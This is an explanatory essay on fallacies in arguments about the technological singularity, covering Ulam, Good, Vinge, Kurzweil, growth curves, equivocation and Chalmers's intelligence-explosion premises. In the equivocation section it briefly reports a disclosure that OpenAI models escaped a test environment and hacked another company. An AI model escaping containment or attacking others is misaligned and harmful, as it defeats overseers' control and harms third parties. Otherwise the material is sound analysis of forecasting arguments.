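# Fallacies in Arguments For and Against the Technological Singularity

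## What the singularity claim says, and what makes an argument about it a fallacy

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that human affairs could not continue as before. In most versions, artificial intelligence (AI) drives this progress. Machines become good enough to improve machines, the improved machines are even better at it, and people can no longer follow what happens. Mathematicians and computer scientists have written about the idea since the 1950s. Critics have attacked it for nearly as long, some calling it careless extrapolation and others calling it a religion.

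In 2026 the word became common in business news. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) describes Silicon Valley leaders who use it for a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a podcast in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). In December he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026). Taken literally, the second remark contradicts the first, because it puts the singularity in the future. Nobody could check either remark because, as Sanders notes, the word has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date.

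### Four statements of the idea

The oldest statement of the singularity claim is a single sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) memorial article for his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it made in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not go on. He was paraphrasing, so the word "singularity" may be his own. In that sentence, Ulam mentions no thinking machines, mechanism or date, and does not say whether the change would be welcome.

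Seven years later, the statistician Good (1965) supplied the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition. Walsh (2016), for example, reproduces the passage in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* but stops just before the condition. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He also thought that human survival depended on building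 it early.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge connected the word "singularity" with the creation of superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising things "within thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it could happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary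 progress in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and its arrival is a point at which "our models must be discarded".

Vinge (2005) later explained in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that he chose the word "singularity" for its mathematical meaning, a place where some regularity breaks down but "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He said the transition might take years (a soft takeoff) or less than a hundred hours (a hard takeoff). He called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", but still the most likely future without a catastrophe.

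The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to its largest audience. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it permanently transforms human life. He attributes this change to exponential growth in many technologies at once, which he treats as a continuation of biological evolution, and expects it to end with people merging with their machines. He calls the period "neither utopian nor dystopian" and states explicitly that growth rates will stay finite, although they will look vertical to people without enhancement. He also reads von Neumann's "singularity" as the explosive stage of an exponential curve, an interpretation that goes well beyond Ulam's sentence. In his later book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he keeps his original date of 2045.

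### What the versions share

Amnon Eden, who ran a London think tank called the Sapience Project, could not assess the critics' arguments because it was unclear what they were attacking. He spent several years looking for what accounts of the singularity had in common. He organised two conference tracks, then co-edited a 2013 book in which a known critic answered each essay. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) concludes that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three elements: superintelligence, meaning minds so far beyond ours that measures such as IQ stop making sense; acceleration, a rising rate of growth in some quantity; and discontinuity, a turning point in history beyond which people cannot see.

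Eden also distinguishes two scenarios that are both called the singularity. In one, artificial minds overtake humanity, which writers usually treat as a danger. In the other, technology enhances human beings until they become superintelligent, which writers usually treat as a deliverance. He blames "endless confusion" on mixing up the two, and the mix-up explains why people disagree about whether the singularity is something to fear or hope for.

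The three elements fit Vinge much better than they fit Ulam's sentence, which doesn't mention superintelligence. Eden's examples of acceleration include intelligence, computations per dollar, economic output and the flow of energy through a system, and evidence that one of these is speeding up need not be evidence that another is. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses as a strong critic, accepts two of the elements, acceleration and superintelligence, but denies the third, discontinuity. He argues that on a cosmic scale the next step matters no more than earlier ones did. Eden wrote his report mainly to expose bad arguments for dismissing worries about AI, so he gives less attention to bad arguments on the other side.

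### Eight claims under one name

To judge an argument one needs a finer division than Eden's. At least eight claims go by the name "singularity", or get bundled with it:

- Human-level AI: machines can do the intellectual work of an ordinary person.
- Superhuman AI, or superintelligence: machines are far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.
- Self-feeding improvement, or recursive self-improvement: AI systems do work that makes later AI systems better at that same work.
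- Accelerating improvement: each gain of a given size comes sooner than the one before.
- Infinite growth by a finite date: some quantity, such as computing speed, grows without limit before a particular moment.
- An unforeseeable future: people living before the change cannot predict what comes after it.
- A date, such as Kurzweil's 2045 or Vinge's 2005 to 2030.
- An outcome: the change will be good for humanity, or bad for it.

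These claims are only loosely connected. Superhuman AI could arrive through decades of human engineering, without a feedback loop. Walsh expected roughly this in 2016, when he put superhuman AI 30 or 40 years away and rejected the idea of runaway improvement. A feedback loop can also be weak, as when an AI system saves its developers a few hours a week. Good's intelligence explosion combines superhuman AI with improvement that feeds on itself and accelerates. *The Singularity*, a much-cited philosophical article by Chalmers from 2010, uses the word "singularity" to mean only this combination.

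Even "intelligence explosion" can mean several things. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. Showing that better software alone is not enough to cause an explosion does not rule out the other two types.

Some of the claims also conflict. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, sorted views of the singularity into three schools, which stress accelerating change, the unknowable future and the intelligence explosion. He argued that the schools support each other in their modest forms but contradict each other in their strong forms. For example, a forecaster who extends today's trend in computing smoothly to 2099, past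 the arrival of superhuman AI, denies both that the future is unforeseeable and that superhuman minds would speed up the trend.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Two items on the list, accelerating improvement and infinite growth, depend on the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Growth is exponential when each doubling takes the same time, as with a quantity that doubles every year. It is hyperbolic when the doubling times shorten so quickly that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, if the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, the formula reaches infinity after two years.

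| Multiple of the starting size | Doubling every year | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | after 1 year | after 1 year |
| 4 | after 2 years | after 1.5 years |
| 8 | after 3 years | after 1.75 years |
| 16 | after 4 years | after 1.875 years |
| 1,024 | after 10 years | 17 hours short of 2 years |
| 1,048,576 | after 20 years | 1 minute short of 2 years |
| infinity | never | at 2 years |

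The right-hand column never gets past two years because 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 2. After *t* years, the first quantity is 2^*t*, which is finite for every *t*. The second is 2/(2 − *t*), whose denominator reaches zero when *t* is 2. Walsh makes the same contrast with 2^*t* and 1/(1 − *t*). The two kinds of growth differ because the exponential quantity grows at a rate proportional to its size, while the hyperbolic one grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size.

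After one year the two quantities are equal, so a single doubling is not enough to tell the curves apart. Showing hyperbolic growth requires several consecutive doubling times, each shorter than the last.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) repeats an argument that Yudkowsky made in 1996 for why the intervals between doublings would shrink. Suppose that researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that these researchers are AI programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years.

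The computer scientist Hutter defines a singularity strictly, as an infinite change in an observable quantity within a finite time. He adds that the laws of physics will probably prevent one. But today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the planet into the best possible computer would still produce a vastly different world. A formula that predicts infinite growth must fail somewhere, but the infinity doesn't show where, and growth that stopped after a millionfold increase would still transform the world.

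Walsh also raises a problem of measurement. We have no natural unit of intelligence, and whether its growth counts as exponential depends on the scale. An exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance. This is a fair objection to anyone who argues from exponential growth in "intelligence" without naming a measure. It is weaker against a claim of hyperbolic growth, because the logarithm of 1/(1 − *t*) still goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1.

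### Valid, sound and fallacious arguments

An argument is valid when its premises, if true, would guarantee its conclusion. For example, one could argue that every exponential trend lasts forever, that computing power has followed an exponential trend, and that this trend will therefore last forever. The argument is valid, but it gives no reason to believe its conclusion because the first premise is false. A sound argument is valid and also has true premises. For example, a quantity that doubles every year doubles ten times in a decade, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so it grows 1,024-fold in a decade.

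A fallacy is a pattern of reasoning that seems to support its conclusion but does not. For example, someone might argue that if an intelligence explosion had begun, AI would be improving fast, and that since AI is improving fast, an intelligence explosion has begun. The conclusion does not follow, because bigger budgets and more researchers would also produce fast improvement. Fast improvement is some evidence of an explosion, since we would expect to see it in one, but it is not proof.

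Most arguments about the future are not deductively valid, and they do not have to be. If a trend has held for fifty years, that is some reason to expect it to hold for another five. The test of such an argument is how much more probable the premises make the conclusion, and the usual mistake is to claim far more support than the premises give.

Objections come in two kinds, which people easily confuse. A rebuttal gives a reason to think a claim is false. For example, computing power will not become infinite, because physics limits how much computing a lump of matter can do. An undercutting objection only removes a reason to think the claim is true. For example, if a forecaster picked a threshold without argument, the forecast does not support the date it predicts.

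Kurzweil predicts that the singularity will come in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his reasoning. He estimates that in the early 2030s the world will build about as much computing capacity each year as all living human brains possess. By the mid-2040s, he estimates, it will build a billion times that much each year, and he places the singularity there. AI Impacts objects that he gives no good reason why the change should wait for the factor of a billion, when the events of the early 2030s might be disruptive enough. If the objection is right, it removes one reason for choosing 2045, but the singularity might still come in 2033, in 2045, or never. To conclude that it will not come in 2045 would be a further mistake, the argument from fallacy, which treats a claim as false because somebody argued for it badly.

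### Equivocation

Equivocation is the fallacy of using a word in one sense in the premises and in another in the conclusion. It is easy to miss because the words match and the argument looks valid. Believers and sceptics both equivocate on "singularity".

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October 2026, "The singularity is here". Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, gives a good deal of evidence. AI systems are more capable than the vast majority of software engineers, and Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. AI has contributed core insights to solutions of longstanding mathematical problems, and biologists have used it to design viruses from scratch. This evidence supports the claims that AI now does work at the frontier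 of science and that it contributes to its own development. Clark first describes the singularity in terms that fit the evidence, as AI speeding up science until people find it hard to keep pace. He then quotes Vinge, who says that greater-than-human intelligence drives the progress and that the old models must be discarded. Clark announces that the singularity is here directly after this quotation.

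Evidence that science is getting faster does not show that the future has become unforeseeable. Clark himself spends much of the speech predicting quicker innovation, new general-purpose technologies, great wealth and possibly great peril. He may be right on every point, including Vinge's, but his argument supports a weaker claim than the one he announces.

Altman's July remark combined two other claims, that the singularity had arrived and that it would be "hugely positive". The arrival of self-improving machines would not show whether they benefit people. ABC News noted that he spoke days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

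The crudest sceptical argument is that nothing in nature grows to infinity, so there will be no singularity. This refutes the claim in Hutter's strict sense, but not Kurzweil's version, in which growth stays finite, or Vinge's, which requires only minds greater than ours.

Walsh is far more careful, and his slip is smaller. He defines the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. He argues against that, but says plainly that he is not arguing against superhuman AI. In his closing paragraph, he suggests that if people have to program superhuman machines laboriously, the effect on the economy and society may be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists predict. But his arguments were about how machines might come to surpass people. The effect on society depends largely on what the machines can do once they exist,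 and machines built that way would still be superhuman. A slower arrival would give people longer to adapt, which might well reduce the disruption, but Walsh does not make that argument.

A reader can check for all of these by replacing each use of "singularity" with the particular claim it stands for. Clark's argument is then that AI does frontier science and helps to build AI, so events have passed beyond what our models can describe. Walsh's is that machine intelligence will not run away exponentially, so superhuman machines may change society less than people expect. The substitution shows that each argument needs another premise. Clark would have to show that forecasts have begun to fail, and Walsh would have to show that how fast the machines arrive matters more than what they can do.

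## The case from accelerating trends

The most familiar argument for a singularity is that technology has been speeding up for as long as anyone can trace it, along a regular curve that reaches extraordinary heights around the middle of this century. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as an evolutionary process in which people use the products of one stage to make the next. Better tools help people make still better ones, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. Success also attracts money, which raises the rate further. Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, but engineers then find another and the growth continues.

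### Computing per dollar

Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, based on 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines span five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The speed $1,000 would buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year when he wrote. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only integrated circuits, so the argument could still hold after Moore's law ends. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and proposed three-dimensional circuits as the successor.

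Kurzweil also offers a mechanism. Computing power per dollar depends on how much people know about building computers, and they gain that knowledge at a rate that depends on the computing power they already have. If both relations are proportional, computing power grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate keeps rising, which he calls double exponential growth. The final formula in his essay contains an algebraic slip and describes slower growth, but his starting equations do lead to a double exponential, so the slip doesn't affect his conclusion. A stronger objection is to his assumption that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much people already know. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, denied this when he wrote of a "complexity brake".

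To get dates from the curve, Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. The date of 2045 that he gave later comes from the same kind of curve with a different threshold. The brain estimate is rough, but if the true figure is ten times higher, the date moves back by only three or four doublings. An error in the doubling time matters much more, because if each doubling takes twice as long, so does the whole wait.

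By 2023, according to the newsletter essay *Halfway to the Singularity*, $1,000 bought only about a hundredth of the computing Kurzweil had forecast, even on his own data. By his own conversion, a factor of 100 amounts to a delay of only about six years. The shortfall more seriously weakens the claim of double exponential growth. From the value his formula gives for 2000 to the level of 2023, computing per dollar doubled about every year and a half on average. Growth remained exponential, but the doubling time had stopped shrinking.

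### Milestones

The computing record covers about a century, but Kurzweil argues that acceleration is far older. He points to the shrinking intervals between great changes. The first forms of life took billions of years to evolve, Homo sapiens took hundreds of thousands, and by the year 1000 a major change in technology took only a century or two. The first chapter of his 2005 book plots such milestones from the big bang to the internet, and they appear to fall along a nearly straight line.

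The data for those charts came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) describes how weak the data were. He had collected fourteen lists of milestones. One came without dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and some entries came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil then added a list that was the average of thirteen of the others, and claimed fifteen independent sources.

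The main problem is the way the charts work, and better lists of milestones would not have solved it. The best-known chart plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, with both scales logarithmic. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) lists the 28 clusters of milestones behind the trend, and a few of them are enough to show the pattern.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years until the next milestone | Wait as a share of age |
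|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life on Earth | 4 billion | 1.9 billion | 48% |
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million | 220 million | 51% |
| Emergence of Homo sapiens | 555,000 | 230,000 | 41% |
| Invention of agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 43% |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Modern physics, radio, electricity | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Over the full list, the wait for the next milestone is always between 35 and 90 per cent of the milestone's age. It cannot exceed 100 per cent, because the next milestone has already happened. It would be very small only if the compiler had packed many milestones close together in the distant past, and people who pick the highlights of cosmic history don't do that. On a chart that covers more than nine powers of ten, the difference between 35 and 90 per cent is hardly visible. Almost any such list will therefore look like a straight line when plotted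 this way.

Kurzweil's line could appear without any acceleration if important events had always happened at a steady rate, but an event's chance of getting onto the list was inversely proportional to its age. The period from 1,000 to 2,000 years ago is ten times as long as the period from 100 to 200 years ago, but each event in it is ten times less likely to be remembered, so both periods contribute the same number of milestones. Modis raises this possibility himself in an afterthought to his chapter, where he says that fading memory would be enough to explain the pattern. The line would then point to the lifetime of whoever compiled the list, whether that was in 1950 or 2045.

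This objection undercuts the milestone charts, but history may still have accelerated. The objection does not apply to the computing record, because one can measure price and speed without deciding what was important.

Even people who accept the milestones make different forecasts from them. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, assumes that all the milestones are equally important and fits two curves to them. On the exponential curve, the next five milestones fall in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while on an S-curve, which levels off, the next two fall in 2033 and 2078. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, finds that a hyperbola fits Kurzweil's series best. The hyperbola reaches infinity in 2029, but Korotayev interprets that date as the point after which change will start to slow down.

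Modis reports that none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential has appeared, and counts this in favour of the S-curve. But he decides what counts as a milestone, so his test has the same weakness as the lists. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he suggests that the S-curve's 2033 milestone could be a cluster of advances that includes AI. An AI milestone dated to 2023 would be ten years too early for the S-curve and fourteen years too late for the exponential.

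### The knee of the curve

In his book, Kurzweil also says that many trends are approaching the "knee" of their exponential curves, the stage at which growth turns explosive. Modis replies that an exponential curve has no knee. He draws four sections of the same curve, and the apparent knee moves from time 70 to time 7 as he stretches the vertical scale. Since 2^(*t* + 10) is 1,024 times 2^*t*, the curve has the same shape ten doublings later, with larger numbers on the vertical axis. Any point can therefore look like the knee if the scale is chosen to fit.

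A particular moment can still matter because of something outside the curve. In Kurzweil's example, the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, and the general public didn't notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million nodes, also in two years, and the effect was conspicuous. The growth rate was the same, but the second increase reached a large part of the population. Anyone who says that AI is at the knee of the curve should name the threshold they mean, such as the point at which a machine can do a certain job for less than a person's wage.

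Modis shows that the knee depends on the observer, but then uses it to estimate how much growth a trend has left. He defines it as the time when growth begins to affect society seriously. For world population, American oil production and the number of transistors on a chip, he finds it at between 3 and 28 per cent of the eventual ceiling. He concludes that any trend now at its knee has less than a hundredfold growth left. But his ceilings for population and transistors were forecasts. In 2012 Modis estimated that transistors per processor would grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's coming flagship processor had about three billion, so this implied a ceiling of roughly 25 billion. By 2022 manufacturers had reached 114 billion.

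### Exponential on which scale?

Chess illustrates Walsh's objection about measuring scales well because it has a standard rating system, in which a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score ten times as much as the weaker one. Suppose a chess program runs on computers that double in speed every two years, and each doubling adds 80 points to its rating.

| Year | Computer speed | Rating | Expected score against the year-0 version |
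|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 |

The rating rises by the same amount every decade, which is linear growth, while the expected score grows exponentially because it is multiplied by ten every decade. Both columns describe the same program playing the same games, so one person can say its skill is growing exponentially and another that it is growing steadily, even if they agree about everything that happens on the board.

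Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that researchers lack an agreed conception of intelligence, so nobody can say which scale is right. But the program overtakes a player rated 2,700 in the eighteenth year whichever column one reads. Forecasts about when machines will be able to do a given job do not depend on the choice of scale, and neither do forecasts about dollars or calculations per second, which already have their own units.

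The choice of scale can also mislead sceptics. After thirty years, the original program would score about one point in a thousand games against the newest one, yet someone who looked only at the ratings could call progress "merely linear" and conclude that nothing dramatic was happening.

### From transistors to intelligence, and to the economy

Computing speed is only an input to AI, while Kurzweil's conclusion is about what AI will be able to do. He acknowledges that the hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and expects the software to come mainly from copying the human brain, with the help of microscopic robots that scan it from inside by about 2030. His forecast of human-level machines therefore depends on a forecast about brain scanning, and the 49 machines on the chart are not evidence for that.

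Walsh adapts an idea of Vinge's to attack the step: a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence is only speed, but it doesn't show that extra computing contributes little. Walsh himself says that the advances in machine learning up to 2016 came largely from larger data sets and bigger neural networks, both of which need more processing power. Developers have since built far more capable systems in much the same way, without copying the human brain. Kurzweil was wrong about the route, but he had reason to expect that cheap computing would matter a great deal. How much capability a given amount of computing adds has to be measured, for example through the research group METR's estimates of how long a task AI systems can complete.

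In *Singularity draft review* (2005), a review of Kurzweil's book, the economist John Quiggin argued that capable machines might still leave the economy much as it was. He was largely unimpressed by biotechnology and nanotechnology, and thought only the appeal to Moore's law deserved serious attention. Outside computing, he wrote, technical change had slowed to a crawl. Americans, for example, spent more time in their cars on basic errands than a generation earlier, and many travelled more slowly.

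In Quiggin's analysis, the effect on growth depends on how much more computing people buy as it gets cheaper, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50 per cent more on computing, and its share of the economy rises. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25 per cent less, and the share falls. In the first case, a growing part of the economy speeds up to the pace of Moore's law. His example is communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990, at least for the kinds that could go digital. In the second case, computing becomes almost free and stops adding to growth. The economy keeps growing at its old rate of about 3 per cent a year only if spending on computing grows at almost exactly the same rate as the rest of the economy.

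Quiggin suggests why this unlikely-looking balance might hold. In weather forecasting, each equal improvement requires several times as much computing as the one before, and many other problems may eventually become like this. The American record up to 2024 fits the balance well. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited*, growth stayed on trend from 2002 to 2024, and the only years above 3.5 per cent were 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil concedes that there is a "productivity puzzle". Computers rapidly became cheaper over those two decades while growth stayed on trend, which is good evidence that more computing power does not automatically produce economic growth.

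In 2005 Quiggin rejected the argument that the singularity was near but did not declare its conclusion false. He refused to rule out an unprecedented boom and thought that even a small chance of one was worth planning for. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reprints the review under a bolder headline, with a subtitle that likens superhuman AI to fusion power and puts it 20 years away. Nothing in the review supports that figure. Weak demand for computing would hold back economic growth whether superhuman AI was two years away or fifty. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) returns to the question he had actually analysed. He finds it "a bit more plausible" that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, but adds that no one can tell for sure.

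### From a trend to an inevitability

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil's law as a trend that is supposed to prove the singularity "not just likely but inevitable". No trend can prove that, however well it fits past data. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) recounts how the physicist Heinz von Foerster developed equations for human population that matched the past with startling accuracy. Extended into the future, they predicted the end of the world on 13 November 2026. That day passed last month, but population growth had departed from his curve decades earlier, when people began to have smaller families.

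A trend is a better guide when we know what keeps it going. Kurzweil's explanation is that each technology follows an S-curve and a new one takes over when the old one levels off. This had happened four times in computing, which is a reason to expect a fifth but not a guarantee. No new technology has sped up Quiggin's slow American drivers. The disagreement is partly about which history to generalise from. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about technological change, and only secondarily about the technology itself.

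Critics often answer that every exponential comes to an end. Modis writes, "Nothing in nature follows a pure exponential," and he is probably right. But the early part of an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. When an S-curve reaches 10 per cent of its ceiling, it differs from the exponential by 11 per cent, and at 1 per cent of the ceiling the difference is only about 1 per cent. Data from that early cannot show whether the ceiling is a hundred or a million times higher. Modis adds that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off, but the ceiling of the larger curve is just as hard to estimate from its early part.

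In the comments on Quiggin's review, one reader told a defender of Kurzweil that once you admit there is a limit, you are only guessing where it is. The defender replied with calculations of how much computing the laws of physics allow in a kilogram of matter, which is vastly more than any existing machine can do. The first reader called this speculative but conceded that it was a much better argument than pointing to a hundred years of past growth. A sceptic who expects the limit to come soon also needs something better than a guess.

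Other critics argue that continuing the doublings leads to absurd results. In *Appendix L*, Bess supposes that the rate of progress doubles after fourteen years, then after another seven, and so on, and says that the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". But Kurzweil does not expect infinite growth. Ord quotes him as saying that it is "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. Kurzweil therefore preferred equations whose solution grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date.

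## The case from machines that design better machines

Kurzweil argued from a long record of acceleration. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need one. It starts from what a capable enough machine could do, and it would be just as strong if technology had hardly changed for centuries. It has two steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, being better than people at all intellectual work, could design better machines than they can.
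2. Therefore there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Step 1 is true by definition, as long as better machines are possible. Chalmers explains how the process then repeats. If people designed the first machine, and it can design a better machine than people can, then it can design a machine better than itself. Its successor is even more intelligent, so by similar reasoning the successor can do the same.

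Step 2 doesn't follow. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, its successor is 10 per cent better, the next is 5 per cent better than that, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on forever. Chalmers uses these percentages to illustrate diminishing returns. The scores go 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9, and never reach 122, so there is no intelligence explosion even though every machine designs a better one.

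Three years before his famous paper, Good (1962) wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". In the same essay he acknowledged that the process might fail. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. A very large brain might be impossible to organise, and a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He answered the last worry by suggesting that the machine could improve itself instead. But he answered the possibility of a ceiling only by judging it unlikely, which doesn't justify the word "unquestionably".

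Some critics make the opposite mistake. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the intelligence explosion as a hypothesis that has gone sixty years without empirical validation. But Good's claim was about what would happen once an ultraintelligent machine existed, and it can't be tested until somebody builds one. The lack of such a machine refutes only his separate forecast that somebody would probably build one in the twentieth century.

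### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. He uses "AI" for a machine as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he places as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

| Premise | Chalmers's time limit | Main support |
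|---|---|---|
| People will create AI | Within centuries | Brain emulation, evolution |
| AI will lead to AI+ | Within decades of AI | Improvable methods |
| AI+ will lead to AI++ | Within decades of AI+ | Good's argument |

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the IEET after he heard Chalmers speak, took "defeaters" to mean anything that might get in the way. The argument would then be nearly empty, since almost anything will happen unless something stops it. He also complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's paper defines all three and excludes Pigliucci's reading. A defeater is something, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, that keeps a system from using an ability it already has. If AI+ systems turned out to be unable to design anything better, the third premise would be false, and their inability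 would not count as a defeater.

However, the definition is unclear on an important point. Chalmers counts limited resources as a defeater, but admits in a footnote that they could also count as a lack of ability. Suppose an AI+ system can design a better chip, but a factory to make it would cost more than anyone can pay. If this counts as a lack of ability, the third premise is false. If it counts as a defeater, the premise is still true, even though the chip is never made.

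To support the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the argument from evolution. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wonders how easily it evolves lives on such a planet, so our existence is poor evidence that it evolves easily. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers took the point seriously enough to rely mainly on emulation and only secondarily on evolution.

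The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, and neither is brain emulation, because copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Much of this is true by definition, but we need evidence that the first method to reach the human level will still have room for improvement. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the upper limit of intelligence, and that seems right.

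### Is human-level ability enough to start?

In Chalmers's version, people can do the work of getting from AI to AI+. Other versions assume that a human-level machine could take over its own improvement immediately. Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, heads one section "Once there is human-level AI there will soon be superintelligence". But the argument has to show that human-level ability is enough to start the process. An average person can't design an AI system. The people who can do it work in large teams, with tools and theories that thousands of others have built. One human-level machine would add only one more member to such a team, and it might not contribute much.

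Defenders reasonably reply that nobody would stop at one machine. Bostrom stresses in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people can copy and edit software and give it more memory and processing power, none of which they can easily do with a brain. Once a company has trained one competent AI researcher, it can run ten thousand copies day and night. Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He says the result would be close to a singularity even if no individual mind in such a system were more intelligent than the best human.

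This reply repairs the argument by adding the premises that there are enough computers to run the copies and that many minds can share the research. Ten thousand copies of a researcher who can't see how to improve the training method may all get stuck in the same place. The reply also makes "human-level" less important, because the argument now depends on how good the whole workforce of machines is at AI research.

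### The proportionality thesis

To support the third premise, Chalmers turns Good's argument into a proof by mathematical induction, which shows that a claim is true of the first member of a series and that, if it is true of one member, it is true of the next. He defines δ as the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ system and its creator. A later machine belongs to the series only if the previous member created it and it is more intelligent than that member by at least δ. If every member creates another, the series must eventually reach superintelligence, because enough increases of at least δ will add up to any level of intelligence.

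The logic is sound, so the conclusion depends on whether every member creates another. Chalmers thinks it does, based on the proportionality thesis that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. At that rate it takes 49 generations to reach a hundred times human intelligence. Chalmers points out that the thesis needs to hold only up to that level, and only for one type of system, which makes it much easier to defend than a law about all possible minds.

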